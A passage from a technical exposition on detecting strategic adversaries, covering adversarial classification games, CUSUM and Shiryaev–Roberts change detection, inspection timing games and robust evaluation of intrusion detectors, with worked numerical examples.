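| 2.00 | 50% | 1.67 | 37% | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| 1.00 | 84% | 1.13 | 55% | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| 0.00 | 98% | 0.75 | 77% | 0.05 | 0.17 |

The attacker holds back only when the defender's cut-off is below about 2.52. At the Bayes cut-off for a prior of 1/10,000, she misses so much that he may as well attack at full strength. As she lowers the cut-off, her detection probability depends more on attacks he will no longer make.

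A lower detection probability doesn't always increase the harm much. If the loss from a missed attack is proportional to its intensity (50m, so a full attack still causes a loss of 100), her expected loss per attack at a cut-off of 2.00 rises only from 50 to about 53. If even a mild attack does the full damage, as when a thief needs only one password, her expected loss rises from 50 to 63.

The damage to deterrence is greater. Suppose the attacker gains m/2 from an undetected attack of intensity m and loses 1 from a detected one, so a full attack has the same payoffs as in the earlier game. In that game, a cut-off of 2.00 was just enough to make him indifferent to attacking. If he can choose the intensity, he can expect to gain about 0.26 by attacking at 1.09, where the detector catches him only 18% of the time. The defender would have to lower the cut-off to about 1.34 to make every intensity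 unprofitable, which would raise the share of harmless events she flags from 2.3% to 9%. If he has an opening in one event in 1,000 and a miss loses her 50m, she loses about 0.091 per event if she deters him and 0.067 if she keeps the cut-off at 2.00 and tolerates his attacks.

### When the attacker controls exactly what the detector sees

In the running example, chance still affects the score, so the attacker can't be sure of staying below the cut-off. Some attackers control their score completely. For example, someone who knows that a server flags any user who logs in 24 times a day can log in 23 times.

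Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, study this case. A user is an attacker with probability p, which both sides know. An ordinary user behaves according to a known distribution, while an attacker picks any pattern of behaviour v he likes. The defender chooses a classifier, meaning a rule that labels each pattern as an attack or as normal. Both sides choose at the same time. The attacker gets a reward R(v), which he keeps even if she detects him, but detection costs him c_d. His payoff is therefore

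R(v) − c_d if she raises an alarm, and R(v) if she doesn't.

The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, and also pays for false alarms. Per attacker, the false alarms cost her

((1 − p)/p) · c_fa · (the share of ordinary behaviour that she flags).

A fixed classifier usually fails against an attacker who shapes the evidence. If the attacker knew the classifier, he would choose the most rewarding pattern it lets through, and the defender would then want to flag that pattern. In most cases of interest, both sides randomise in every equilibrium.

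There are a great many classifiers to randomise over. With 100 possible patterns, she has 2^100 ways to decide which ones to flag. Dritsoula and her co-authors prove that she needs only 101 of them, each of which flags every pattern whose reward to the attacker is above some threshold. Their argument has three steps:

1. Payoffs depend only on how likely she is to flag each pattern, and not on which classifier does the flagging.
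2. In equilibrium, a more rewarding pattern is at least as likely to raise an alarm as a less rewarding one. Otherwise, the attacker would never use the less rewarding pattern, and flagging it would only cause false alarms.
3. She can produce any detection probability that rises with the reward by drawing a threshold at random from a suitable distribution.

The attacker's indifference determines that distribution. He is willing to use two neighbouring rewards, r₁ and r₂, only if the extra reward equals the extra expected loss from detection. The probability of detection must therefore be (r₂ − r₁)/c_d higher at r₂ than at r₁, so she uses the threshold between them with that probability.

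The defender must be indifferent too. Flagging a pattern gains her c_d if an attacker produced it and costs her c_fa if an ordinary user did. She is indifferent when

(attacker's probability of v) / (ordinary user's probability of v) = (1 − p) · c_fa / (p · c_d).

The left-hand side is the likelihood ratio, and the right-hand side is the threshold in the Bayes rule, where c_d is the loss from a miss. The attacker uses only the most rewarding patterns, in the same proportions as an ordinary user but more often, so that the defender can never tell from the evidence whether to raise an alarm. A lower prior raises the threshold, so the attacker can concentrate on fewer and more rewarding patterns before the evidence justifies an alarm.

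In one of Dritsoula and colleagues' numerical examples, a user can access a server up to 100 times. Ordinary users do so 20 times on average, following a binomial distribution. One user in five is an attacker, who gains 1 from each access and loses 120 if detected. The defender loses 140 for each false alarm. Their formulas give an equilibrium in which the defender never flags 23 accesses or fewer, uses each threshold from 24 to 100 with probability 1/120, and raises no alarm about 36% of the time. An attacker gains 24 from 24 accesses, with an expected loss of 1 from detection, and 100 from 100 accesses, with an expected loss of 77. His expected net gain is 23 for any number of accesses from 23 upwards.

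The defender lets 100 accesses pass a third of the time, even though ordinary users almost never reach 40. If she always flagged 100, the attacker would stop choosing it, and the extra alarms would catch nobody.

With the same formulas, a lower prior helps the attacker. At a prior of 1/50, the defender ignores up to 29 accesses. At 1/10,000, she ignores up to 36, and the attacker can count on a payoff of 36. He doesn't need to know her costs precisely. Dritsoula and her co-authors find that his payoff changes in steps as the cost of a false alarm rises, and in this example any cost between about 115 and 159 gives him the same equilibrium payoff.

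The defender's mixture also minimises her worst-case loss, even against an attacker who behaves irrationally, because the game has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game. She can therefore announce the mixture, provided she keeps each threshold she draws from it secret. In the server example, her loss per attacker is about 25.5, including false alarms. If she had to announce a single fixed threshold, the best would be 32. The attacker would then make 31 accesses, and she would lose about 32.8.

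These results assume that the attacker keeps his reward after detection. That assumption is reasonable for a malicious app that has already collected its users' data, but not for spam, which earns nothing if the filter stops it. The penalty for detection must also be the same for every attack, so the results don't cover fines that grow with the amount a tax evader hides. The attacker and defender must both know the payoffs and how ordinary users behave.

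Dritsoula and colleagues also test whether watching a second feature helps. The defender first counts a user's accesses to a valuable server, then starts measuring how many of the user's connections fail too, since people scanning a network for weaknesses tend to have many failures. Her payoff rises while the attacker doesn't know about the second measurement, but once he adapts to it, she keeps only a small part of the improvement.

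### When the defender doesn't know what the attacker wants

*Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings Under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021) removes two of these restrictions. The attacker's gain from an undetected attack and his loss from a detected one can each depend on the attack in any way. The defender also doesn't know which of several types of attacker she faces, only how likely each type is.

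The analysis works directly with the detection probability, π(v), that the defender assigns to each pattern v. She draws a random number between 0 and 1 and raises an alarm if π(v) is at least as large as that number. If one transaction has a detection probability of 0.3 and another 0.8, a draw of 0.5 flags only the second.

This covers an adversary who earns m if undetected and nothing if detected. Suppose, unlike in the running example, that he controls his score exactly, and that she wants to limit his payoff to 1. She needs

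m · (1 − π(m)) ≤ 1, so π(m) must be at least 1 − 1/m.

She can then ignore intensities up to 1, flag an intensity of 1.25 with probability 0.2, and flag an intensity of 2 with probability 0.5. If a second type of attacker valued every attack twice as highly and she wanted to limit him to 1.5, she would have to flag an intensity of 2 with probability 0.625. To hold both types to their limits, she must use the higher of the two probabilities for each intensity, which adds false alarms even if the second type does not exist.

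In any equilibrium, the defender's strategy gives her the best payoff she can guarantee, averaged over the types of attacker. Roussillon and Loiseau point out that this is also true if the attacker observes her strategy before acting. Their rule has few parameters, however many patterns are possible. She can learn them from labelled examples without knowing beforehand how normal users behave, how common attacks are or how likely each type is. This makes the rule more practical than the earlier method, but she still needs to know the most and the least that each type could gain. A type she has never thought of gets no weight, as with the unforeseen attackers in adversarial risk analysis.

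### How more observations reduce the importance of the prior

A defender often sees many events from the same source before she has to decide. *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games* (Yasodharan and Loiseau, 2019) models a source that has a fixed probability θ of being an attacker. An ordinary source produces n independent observations from a known distribution P₀. An attacker instead chooses a distribution q from a permitted set, at a cost c(q). His n observations are drawn from q, so he controls their distribution but not their individual values.

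The attacker's payoff is

(probability of no alarm under q) − c(q),

and the defender's is

−[(probability of no alarm under q) + γ · (false alarm probability)].

The constant γ is the likelihood ratio threshold from the Bayes rule, with θ as the prior.

This game always has an equilibrium, although the attacker may have to randomise. The defender can use an ordinary likelihood ratio test, with the attack distribution averaged over the attacker's mixed strategy. She needs to randomise only when the ratio equals γ. In the server example, by contrast, the attacker could create such ties wherever he operated.

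Yasodharan and Loiseau couldn't calculate the equilibrium in general, but they worked out how fast errors shrink as n grows. Let q* be the attack distribution that costs the attacker least. In the long run, the defender's total error falls roughly as e^(−nC), where C is the Chernoff information between P₀ and q*:

C = max over s from 0 to 1 of −ln Σ P₀(i)^(1−s) · q*(i)^s,

with the sum taken over all possible values i of an observation. This is the same rate as in an ordinary test of P₀ against q*, with no strategic attacker at all. As the defender gathers more data, disguising the attack helps less and less, so the attacker settles on the cheapest option.

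The probability θ doesn't appear in C. It affects only γ, which stays fixed as the number of observations, n, grows. On a logarithmic scale, the defender compares a sum of n terms with ln γ, so the cut-off for the average term is (ln γ)/n, which shrinks towards zero.

The effect is already large for small n in the running example. Suppose a source produces either only harmless events or only attacks at full intensity, and the defender applies the Bayes rule to the source's average score.

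| Events observed from the source | Attackers caught with a prior of 1/100 | Attackers caught with a prior of 1/10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 9.6% |
| 4 | 98% | 80% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.3% |

An adversary gains a great deal from knowing that the defender's prior is low when there is only one event, but almost nothing when there are ten. A defender who can wait for more evidence may therefore reduce her exposure more by waiting than by arguing about the prior, though waiting doesn't help if the first event does all the damage.

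The result assumes that every permitted attack differs enough from normal behaviour not to fall on the normal side of the boundary that the defender would use against q*. Yasodharan and Loiseau show what happens otherwise, using a source of zeros and ones that normally produces ones half the time. The attacker can choose any rate from 60% to 90%, and 90% takes the least effort. The boundary for testing 50% against 90% is at about 73%, so an attacker who makes the extra effort to move closer to 50% can get past it. The error rate then shrinks with an exponent of about 0.032 per observation instead of the 0.111 the theorem would predict. Ignoring factors that change more slowly, that means an error of about 4% after 100 observations instead of about 0.002%.

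The adversary in the running example can choose any intensity down to zero, so he breaks this assumption too. If the defender averages 100 scores and keeps her false alarm probability at 2.3%, his best intensity falls from 1.67 to 0.167, and she still catches him only 37% of the time. In general, his best intensity is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations, and her chance of catching him stays the same.

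### When the attacker can alter the records

The attackers described so far choose how to behave. Others tamper with the record of what happened, for instance by editing a photograph to remove the traces that identify the camera. They may also tamper with innocent records to cause false alarms, for example by planting another camera's traces in a picture. Tondi, Merhav and Barni (2018), in *Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries*, analyse attackers who do both.

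A source produces a sequence of n symbols, which follow distribution P₀ under normal conditions and P₁ under attack. The attacker sees the sequence and may alter it, but the average change per symbol cannot exceed Δ₀ for normal sequences or Δ₁ for attack sequences. The defender sees the altered sequence and decides using only how often each symbol appears.

There are two versions of the game, and both are zero-sum. In the Neyman–Pearson version, the defender must keep the false alarm probability below e^(−nλ), whatever the attacker does to normal sequences, and the payoff is the miss probability. The number λ sets how quickly false alarms must become rarer as sequences get longer. In the Bayesian version, the defender minimises

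(miss probability) + e^(an) · (false alarm probability),

where a sets the balance between the two. With a fixed prior and fixed losses, a is 0, because multiplying an error by a constant doesn't change how fast it shrinks.

The same attack works in both versions. Suppose a sequence of 1,000 bits has at least 100 zeros and 100 ones, and the attacker may change up to 100 bits. He randomly picks how many zeros and how many ones to flip, with every allowed pair of numbers equally likely, then picks their positions at random. He doesn't need to know the defender's rule or either distribution. If the two limits are equal, he also doesn't need to know whether the sequence he is altering is normal.

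This attack is asymptotically optimal, meaning that for long sequences no other attack makes the errors shrink more slowly. There are only 5,151 allowed pairs in this example, so the attacker picks the best one with a probability of at least 1 in 5,151. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the sequence length, which is too slow to affect the exponential rate at which the errors shrink.

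A factor of 5,151 matters to a real attacker, however. If the best change would always get him past the detector, the random method might succeed only once in 5,151 attempts, so an attacker who knows the detector would make the best change instead. The theorem is more useful to the defender, because she can use it to work out how fast her errors will shrink against the worst attack without guessing what the attacker knows.

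In the Neyman–Pearson version, the defender also has a rule that is asymptotically best whatever the attacker does. She considers every sequence that the attacker could have turned into the one she sees, and finds the one whose symbol frequencies are closest, in relative entropy, to P₀, the distribution under normal conditions. Call that distance d. She raises an alarm if d is at least λ, and otherwise with probability e^(−n(λ − d)). She needs to know P₀ and the limit Δ₀, but not P₁. In the Bayesian version, her best rule depends on the attack she expects, so the equilibrium is weaker.

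Some pairs of sources are too similar for any such rule to separate. Their similarity is measured by the "earth mover's distance", the smallest average change per symbol that would turn one distribution into the other. If changes are measured by a proper distance, both errors can shrink exponentially only when the earth mover's distance is greater than Δ₀ + Δ₁. Suppose that normal sequences contain 20% ones and attack sequences contain 50%, so the distance is 0.3. An attacker who can change 30% of the symbols in attack sequences, or 15% in each kind, can make the two look alike. Since only the sum matters, a defender who protects her attack records but lets outsiders alter normal ones may still lose the ability to tell the two kinds apart.

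Neither the prior nor the severity of errors affects this limit. A defender who has reached it needs data that the attacker can't alter as much, such as logs kept on a separate machine.

Pan, Li and Tan (2022), in *Asymptotic Nash Equilibrium for the M-ary Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Game*, let the defender decide when to stop collecting data. She wants to identify the correct hypothesis from as few observations as possible while keeping her errors below a set limit, and the attacker distorts the data to make her take longer. Pan, Li and Tan find an equilibrium that holds as the permitted error approaches zero. The defender can decide sooner if the attacker doesn't know which hypothesis is true and has to distort the data in the same way under all of them.

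### When a fixed rule does as well as a random one

The attacker chooses his intensity in both the server example and the running example, but the two call for different rules because only the running example has a noisy score. In the server example, if the defender always flags 24 accesses, the detection probability jumps from 0 at 23 accesses to 1 at 24, so the attacker stops at 23. In the running example, a fixed cut-off of 2.00 catches 16% of attacks at an intensity of 1, 31% at 1.5 and 50% at 2. The noise already makes detection uncertain, so the attacker can't avoid detection by staying just below the cut-off.

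Adding more randomness there would only hurt the defender. Suppose she switches between cut-offs of 1 and 3 with equal probability. She flags 8% of harmless events and catches 26% of attacks at an intensity of 1 and 50% at an intensity of 2. A fixed cut-off of 1.41 also flags 8% of harmless events, but catches 34% and 72% of attacks at those intensities. For any mixture of cut-offs, a fixed cut-off that flags the same share of harmless events catches more attacks at every intensity, because a higher score is always stronger evidence of an attack, however intense the attack is. She can announce the fixed cut-off without losing anything.

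The Neyman–Pearson version of Yasodharan and Loiseau's game gives a similar result when each observation is either zero or one. Whatever the attacker does, the defender's best rule is to count the ones and raise an alarm if the count exceeds a threshold. Tondi and colleagues also note that if the attacker doesn't alter normal sequences, a fixed test performs as well as the random one in the long run.

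Randomising helps when the attacker controls the evidence precisely enough to stop just short of a known threshold. It can also help when different attacks leave different traces, since he can then choose the kind that a fixed rule handles worst. As with the watchdog, the defender can publish the probabilities but must keep the results of the draws secret. She also has to draw often enough. If she picks a threshold at random on Monday and keeps it all week, an attacker can learn it by probing on Tuesday and stay just short of it from Wednesday on.

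## Detecting an attack whose starting time is chosen

With ten events from the same source, the defender in the running example catches 99.3% of attackers even if her prior is 1/10,000. That calculation assumes that a source produces either only harmless events or only attacks. An adversary who chooses when to start can produce harmless events for as long as he likes and then attack. If the defender assumes that sources never change, his earlier harmless events make her less likely to detect the attacks that follow.

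### How good conduct builds up credit

Repeated updating is easiest to follow in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that a source is hostile. Each event adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, which in the running example is 2x − 2 for a score of x. Harmless events score 0 on average and attacks score 2, so on average a harmless event lowers the log-odds by 2 and an attack raises them by 2.

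With a prior of 1/10,000, the log-odds of hostility start at about −9.2. The defender raises an alarm when the probability of hostility passes 1 in 101, which is a log-odds of −4.6. A source that attacks from the start reaches this threshold after two or three events. A source that first produces 50 harmless events lowers its log-odds to about −109, and then needs about 52 attacks to reach the threshold. After 1,000 harmless events, it would need about 1,002 attacks.

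Log-odds of −109 mean a probability of about 1 in 10^47, and nobody should be that sure of someone else's intentions. The arithmetic is still right for the question the defender asked, which was whether the source had been hostile all along. Fifty harmless events are overwhelming evidence that it had not. They are much weaker evidence about what it will do next, and her model did not allow for the source becoming hostile later.

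She would do better to ignore the past and judge each event alone. With the cut-off at 3.30, she then catches 9.6% of attacks, so on average she catches the adversary at about his tenth attack, however well he behaved before. He may also lose nothing by behaving well at first, since an adversary in Axelrod's timing model would have waited for high stakes anyway.

### Allowing for a change at every step

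Quickest change detection is the branch of statistics that deals with this problem. In its models, observations follow one distribution until some unknown time and another afterwards. The goal is to find rules that detect the change soon after it happens without too many false alarms. Veeravalli and Banerjee's *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) sets out the main results.

In Albert Shiryaev's Bayesian version, the defender assumes that if the change has not happened yet, it has the same probability ρ of happening at each step. Let p now be her estimate that it has already happened. She updates p in two stages:

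1. Before looking at the next event, she raises p to p + (1 − p)ρ, in case the source has changed since the last one.
2. She then multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio of the new event, as in ordinary updating.

She raises an alarm when p reaches a set level. Shiryaev proved that, if her assumptions are right, no other rule has a shorter average delay for the same probability of raising the alarm before the change.

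The first stage keeps the estimate p at or above ρ before each new event. With ρ = 1/10,000, the log-odds before an event are never below −9.2, so a source with 1,000 past harmless events has little advantage over a newcomer. If the defender wants to be 99% sure before raising an alarm, the log-odds have to rise from −9.2 to 4.6, which takes about seven attacks.

A defender who thinks attacks are rare will set ρ low, which lowers the floor. Each tenfold cut in ρ delays detection by about 1.15 attacks, so detection takes about nine attacks if ρ is one in a million and about 13 if it is one in a billion. An adversary who knows that ρ is very low therefore gains only a few extra attacks. But if the defender sets ρ to zero, the floor disappears and she returns to ordinary updating, which gives unlimited credit for good conduct.

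She can avoid this by dividing the odds by ρ before letting ρ go to zero. The result is the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which tracks a number R that starts at zero:

new R = (1 + old R) × likelihood ratio of the new event.

Even though ρ has vanished, adding 1 still provides a floor, so the next likelihood ratio multiplies a number that is at least 1, however small R has become. The defender sets the alarm level for R by deciding how often she can tolerate a false alarm. With a level of 10,000, the average number of events before a false alarm is at least 10,000.

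Setting ρ too high causes a different problem, because she then becomes surer of a change simply as time passes. If ρ is 1% and the events carry almost no information, she will be 99% sure of a change after 459 events, even if none of them looked suspicious. A constant ρ also describes a machine that breaks down at random better than an adversary who chooses when to attack.

### Resetting the total at zero

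The cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, needs no probability of change at all. E. S. Page proposed it in 1954 for industrial quality control. The defender adds up the logarithms of the likelihood ratios as before, but whenever the total falls below zero she resets it to zero:

new W = the larger of 0 and (old W + logarithm of the new likelihood ratio).

She raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold b.

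The table covers a source whose first 50 harmless events have brought the ordinary running total to −100. The source then produces four more harmless events before it starts attacking. The CUSUM threshold is ln(10,000), or about 9.2.

| Event | Score | Change | Ordinary total | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.3 | −1.4 | −101.4 | 0 |
| Harmless | −0.9 | −3.8 | −105.2 | 0 |
| Harmless | 1.4 | +0.8 | −104.4 | 0.8 |
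| Harmless | 0.2 | −1.6 | −106.0 | 0 |
| Attack | 2.3 | +2.6 | −103.4 | 2.6 |
| Attack | 1.5 | +1.0 | −102.4 | 3.6 |
| Attack | 2.9 | +3.8 | −98.6 | 7.4 |
| Attack | 2.2 | +2.4 | −96.2 | 9.8 (alarm) |

The CUSUM is the height of the ordinary total above its lowest point so far. After the fourth attack, it is −96.2 minus −106.0, or 9.8. The depth of the lowest point doesn't matter, so the adversary gains nothing from having behaved well for years instead of days.

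### The worst moment to start

Without a probability for the change, the defender cannot average the delay over possible starting times. She can instead look at the worst case. Write ν for the time when the attack starts and T for the time of the alarm. She requires that false alarms come at least γ events apart on average, and then tries to make the worst average delay as short as possible. Statisticians use two definitions of the worst case:

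- Gary Lorden (1971) takes the largest average of T − ν over every starting time and every possible run of events before it.
- Moshe Pollak (1985) takes the largest average of T − ν over every starting time, given only that no alarm has come before ν.

Lorden's definition of worst-case detection delay suits an attacker who sees the same evidence as the defender and can start when that evidence favours him. Pollak's suits an attacker who knows only that the defender has not yet raised an alarm. Lorden's worst-case delay is never shorter than Pollak's. Veeravalli and Banerjee call it somewhat pessimistic, but it seems about right for a well-informed attacker.

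Lorden showed that the CUSUM's worst-case detection delay is close to the smallest possible when false alarms are very rare. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that the CUSUM is exactly optimal under Lorden's definition, and *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) points out that his proof covers any required γ of at least 1. The classical result assumes that the observations are independent and that the defender knows both distributions.

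For the CUSUM, the two worst cases are the same. W is never below zero, so the adversary does best by starting when W is zero. In the running example, W is zero about 80% of the time when events are harmless, so waiting for that moment gains him little over starting at random.

Pollak's version of the problem is harder. As false alarms become rarer, the delay of the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure comes within a constant of the shortest possible, and the procedure does better if R starts at a carefully chosen value above zero. But *Pollak's Minimax Quickest Change Detection* (2026) notes that the exact results for such procedures are for related criteria and don't solve Pollak's problem for a given γ.

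Engineers already choose between these approaches based on what they know about when the attack will start. *Quickest Bayesian and non-Bayesian detection of false data injection attack* (2020) considers an attacker who feeds false sensor readings to a remote monitor, and uses a generalised CUSUM when the distribution of the starting time is unknown.

### How long detection takes

When false alarms are rare, the average delay of the CUSUM is approximately

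ln(γ) / D,

where D is the information per observation, meaning the average amount by which an attack raises the log-odds. If attacks shift the average score by m, then D = m²/2. The next table gives the delay for γ = 10,000 and compares it with judging each event alone, a method that Walter Shewhart introduced for factories before Page.

| Shift in the score | Information per observation | Average delay with the CUSUM | Average delay judging each event alone |
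|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | about 5 | about 23 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | about 74 | about 1,600 |

The formula gives only the leading term. Under a closer approximation for normally distributed scores, the first CUSUM figure is still between 4 and 5, but the second falls to about 50.

The CUSUM's detection delay depends on the logarithm of γ, so a defender can be more cautious without adding much delay. Raising γ from 10,000 to a million increases the delay by only 50%. For a single event, the same change would cut the detection probability from 4.3% to about 0.3%.

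### Harm and detectability

Weak attacks take much longer to detect, so they can do more damage in total. In the earlier case where the defender loses 50m from each missed attack of intensity m, a full-strength attack (m = 2) causes a loss of 100 per event and lasts about 4.6 events, for a total of about 460. An attack of intensity 0.5 causes a loss of only 25 per event but lasts about 74 events, for a total of about 1,840. Halving the intensity doubles the total loss, as long as the adversary has enough time.

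*Quickest Detection of Adversarial Attacks Against Correlated Equilibria* (Kazari, Kanellopoulos and Dán, 2025) studies this trade-off as a game. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator, such as a map service that sends drivers along different routes, privately recommends an action to each player, and nobody gains by ignoring the advice if everyone else follows it. The adversary takes over the mediator at some point and changes how often it makes each combination of recommendations to hurt one player. That player sees only her own payoffs and must decide when to raise an alarm.

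The game is zero-sum. The victim loses a fixed amount if she raises a false alarm, and otherwise loses whatever the attack takes from her before she detects it. The adversary chooses how to change the recommendations and when to start, and he may start at random or in response to the payoffs so far. Kazari et al. require him to do an average harm of at least ε per round. Without this limit, he could choose an almost harmless attack that lasted almost forever, which makes little sense in a game that will end.

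For any given level of detectability, the adversary does the most harm by multiplying the probability of each of the victim's payoffs u by e^(−θu), then rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1. A larger θ means a stronger attack. With θ = 0.07, for example, payoffs of 9 become about a third less frequent relative to payoffs of 3. As the cost of a false alarm grows, the adversary's best choice is the weakest attack of this kind that still does the minimum harm.

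The victim's best reply is a generalised CUSUM that covers every attack in the family. She runs an ordinary CUSUM designed for the weakest attack and also adds up her payoffs over recent stretches of different lengths, so that she notices a stronger attack sooner.

Kazari and colleagues tested this on a small two-player game with an average payoff of 6.08 per round and a minimum harm of 0.5. They ran 1,000 episodes for each of four attacks and 1,000 with no attack. With false alarms about 50,000 rounds apart, the victim took about 500 rounds to detect the weakest permitted attack, close to the formula's prediction of about 600. That attack did the most harm, but it reduced her total payoff by less than 250, compared with the roughly 300,000 she would earn between false alarms. Stronger attacks in the family did less total harm because she detected them sooner.

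The second test used a model of the Sioux Falls road network in which 528 players each choose among five routes. The researchers could only approximate the equilibrium, but the detector still found the attacks promptly and limited the damage.

The defender's guarantee covers only this family of attacks, and an adversary who knows her rule might do more harm with an attack outside it. In both tests, the only attack from outside the family was chosen at random. The detector handled it well, but a random attack is a weak test, and nobody trained an adversary to look for weaknesses in the rule.

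The defender can also use the minimum harm to decide how weak an attack she needs to detect. If the game will last 500 rounds and she can bear a loss of 250, she can set ε at 0.5. She may miss an attack that takes less than that per round, but it can't take more than 250 before the game ends.

### Inspections at chosen times

An inspector who visits a site once or twice a year can't monitor it continuously, so she, like the attacker, has to choose when to act. Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, consider a plant that might start releasing waste at any time during a year. The inspector can make one unannounced visit, and a perfect inspection at the end of the year finds any violation. The operator wants to maximize the time between violation and detection, which the inspector wants to minimize.

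If the operator knew the date of the visit, he could start his violation just after it, or at the beginning of the year if the visit came late. The inspector's best choice of a known date is the middle of the year, which gives him six months of undetected violation. By choosing the date at random, she can hold him to an average of 1/e of a year, or about 4.4 months, if her visit always detects a violation. She never visits in the last 37% of the year, because a violation found that late has little time left to run. The operator must also randomise, starting at the beginning of the year with probability 37% and otherwise at a random moment before her last possible date.

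They mainly study inspections that can give wrong results. The operator doesn't notice a visit unless it produces an alarm. If the alarm is false, he learns that the only visit is over and starts violating immediately. Even so, false alarms matter much less than misses. By their formula, a false alarm probability of 10% raises the operator's average from 4.4 to 4.5 months, while missing half of all violations raises it to 7.3.

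Avenhaus and Krieger (2011), in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, allow two visits a year to a nuclear plant and give the operator the option of behaving legally. He can start a violation only at the beginning of the year or just after a visit, so the inspector doesn't need to randomise. Let d be his gain per year of undetected violation, b the penalty when the inspector finds it, and f his loss from a false alarm. He behaves legally if

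b/d ≥ 1/(3 − 2β) + (α · f/d) · (3 − β)/(3 − 2β).

With perfect inspections, the penalty must be worth at least four months of violation. If each visit misses half of all violations, it must be worth six months. In the article's numerical example, the expected loss from a false alarm at each visit is also worth a tenth of a year's gain, which raises the required penalty to seven and a half months. (The article prints 0.575 of a year, but its formula gives 0.625.) The penalty in the example is worth nine months, so the operator complies.

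They conclude that inspectors can ignore false alarms when planning dates. This works in their example. Accounting for false alarms moves the recommended visits from three and six months to about two and four and a half, but the original dates would still keep the operator honest. False alarms also raise the required penalty by a quarter, so whoever sets the penalty can't ignore them.

Rudolf Avenhaus and Morton Canty solved a version in 2005 in which the inspector chooses the second date only after the first visit. Her best dates and both sides' payoffs are the same as when she fixes both dates in advance, although waiting should help her. Once she has cleared up a false alarm, she knows that the operator had not started before then. Avenhaus and Krieger suggest that the operator cancels this advantage by changing how often he starts after the first visit, though they admit that this explanation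 has a weak point.

### Slow and intermittent attacks

A CUSUM works well only against attacks at least roughly as strong as the one it is designed for. In the running example, an attack of intensity m changes W by 2m − 2 on average, so attacks of intensity below 1 tend to lower it. With false alarms 10,000 events apart, a CUSUM designed for full-strength attacks takes about 270 events to detect an attack of intensity 0.5, while one designed for that intensity takes about 50. Designing for too weak an attack adds much less delay. A CUSUM designed for an intensity of 0.5 takes about eight events to detect a full-strength attack, instead of four or five. A defender who is unsure how strong an attack will be should therefore design for the weaker one.

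The adversary can also spread out full-strength attacks. If he attacks in one event out of three, W falls by an average of two-thirds per event. Because W resets at zero, he can't use harmless events to offset an attack in advance, but each harmless event after an attack still offsets some of the evidence from it.

An adversary who knows how rarely the defender accepts false alarms can adjust the strength of his attack to match. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) studies an adversary who makes his attack look more like normal behaviour as γ rises, and *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2025) treats a similar problem for signals observed continuously. If the attack stays the same, raising γ from 10,000 to a million lengthens the detection delay by only half. If the adversary also halves the attack's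 intensity, the delay grows to six times its original length. A defender who thinks attacks are unlikely will usually insist on a high γ, so a low estimate of the risk can still help the adversary.

Cárdenas found a steeper penalty in his work on wireless devices that cheat when sharing a channel. With the thresholds of his sequential test fixed, the time to detection and the time to a false alarm both grew exponentially as the cheating became milder. The test still did better than DOMINO, an earlier detector that counts suspicious periods, at every setting he compared.

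### A single decisive act

None of these procedures helps much if the attack is over in one event, because a short average delay is of little use once the defender has suffered the whole loss. With the CUSUM at zero and a threshold of 9.2, an attack would have to score above 5.6 to raise an alarm immediately, and only about one in 6,000 does. Judging each event alone with a cut-off of 3.30 catches 9.6% of attacks. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* makes a similar point about brief changes, where detection after the change ends may come too late to prevent the loss.

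To detect an attack that consists of a single act, the defender has to use the rules for single events, with a cut-off that allows for the size of the loss. If preparations for the attack leave traces over several events, she can use a CUSUM on those traces.

### When normal behaviour drifts

The procedures also assume that harmless behaviour stays the same. If a new product or a change in working hours raises the average harmless score from 0 to 0.5, the CUSUM designed for full-strength attacks will produce a false alarm about every 270 events instead of every 10,000. An attack of intensity 0.5 takes just as long to detect because it produces identical scores, so the defender needs other evidence to tell the two apart.

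She might compare each score with the average of roughly the last 1,000 to keep her idea of normal up to date. This removes the extra false alarms, but an adversary can move the average himself. If he raises his intensity by 0.00005 per event, he reaches full strength after 40,000 events, while his scores stay only about 0.025 above the average and alarms become only slightly more frequent. A fixed reference period would expose him but bring back the false alarms from harmless drift. Comparing his scores with those of similar sources he doesn't control avoids both problems, as long as harmless changes affect all the sources in the same way.

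## Testing the rule and revising it from data

A defender can compare a new source with similar ones only if she knows how those sources normally behave. Every other detection rule also relies on estimates from past events, such as what scores attacks get and how often they happen. A test on past events shows how well a rule would have worked then, but attackers and harmless users may behave differently later. The defender therefore needs to know how badly a rule could perform if its estimates are wrong, and which later data should be allowed to change the rule.

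### Ordinary and robust evaluation

The robust evaluation by Cárdenas and colleagues compares detectors by the lowest cost each can guarantee against the worst permitted intruder, whereas an ordinary evaluation uses their lowest expected cost at the estimated base rate.

The intruder in their watchdog example could change only how often he attacked. Here he can also make the detector perform worse, within two limits. A share β of the attacks that the detector would have caught now get past it, and a share α of the harmless events that would have passed now raise an alarm:

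P_D falls to (1 − β) · P_D, and P_FA rises to α + (1 − α) · P_FA.

The limit α also allows for innocent changes, such as a new program that nobody ran during the test.

A defender who measures cost usually does worst against an intruder who attacks as often as he can. If she instead measures the share of alarms that are real, she does worst against one who attacks as rarely as he can, because more of the alarms are then false.

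A robust evaluation covers only intruders who stay within the limits it assumes. Cárdenas and Baras compare this to cryptography, where a cipher may be secure against an attacker who sees only encrypted messages but not against one who can also obtain the encryption of messages he chooses.

### The buffer-overflow experiment

Cárdenas and colleagues tried both methods on computer logs from the 1998 DARPA test. They looked for buffer overflows, attacks that feed a program more data than it has room for, so that the surplus overwrites other parts of memory. Their simple detector raised an alarm whenever a program ran with a buffer longer than a set threshold. The two weeks of logs they used for evaluation contained 81,108 program executions, including 13 attacks, a base rate of 1.6 in 10,000. They set the penalty at 100 for a false alarm and 850 for a miss.

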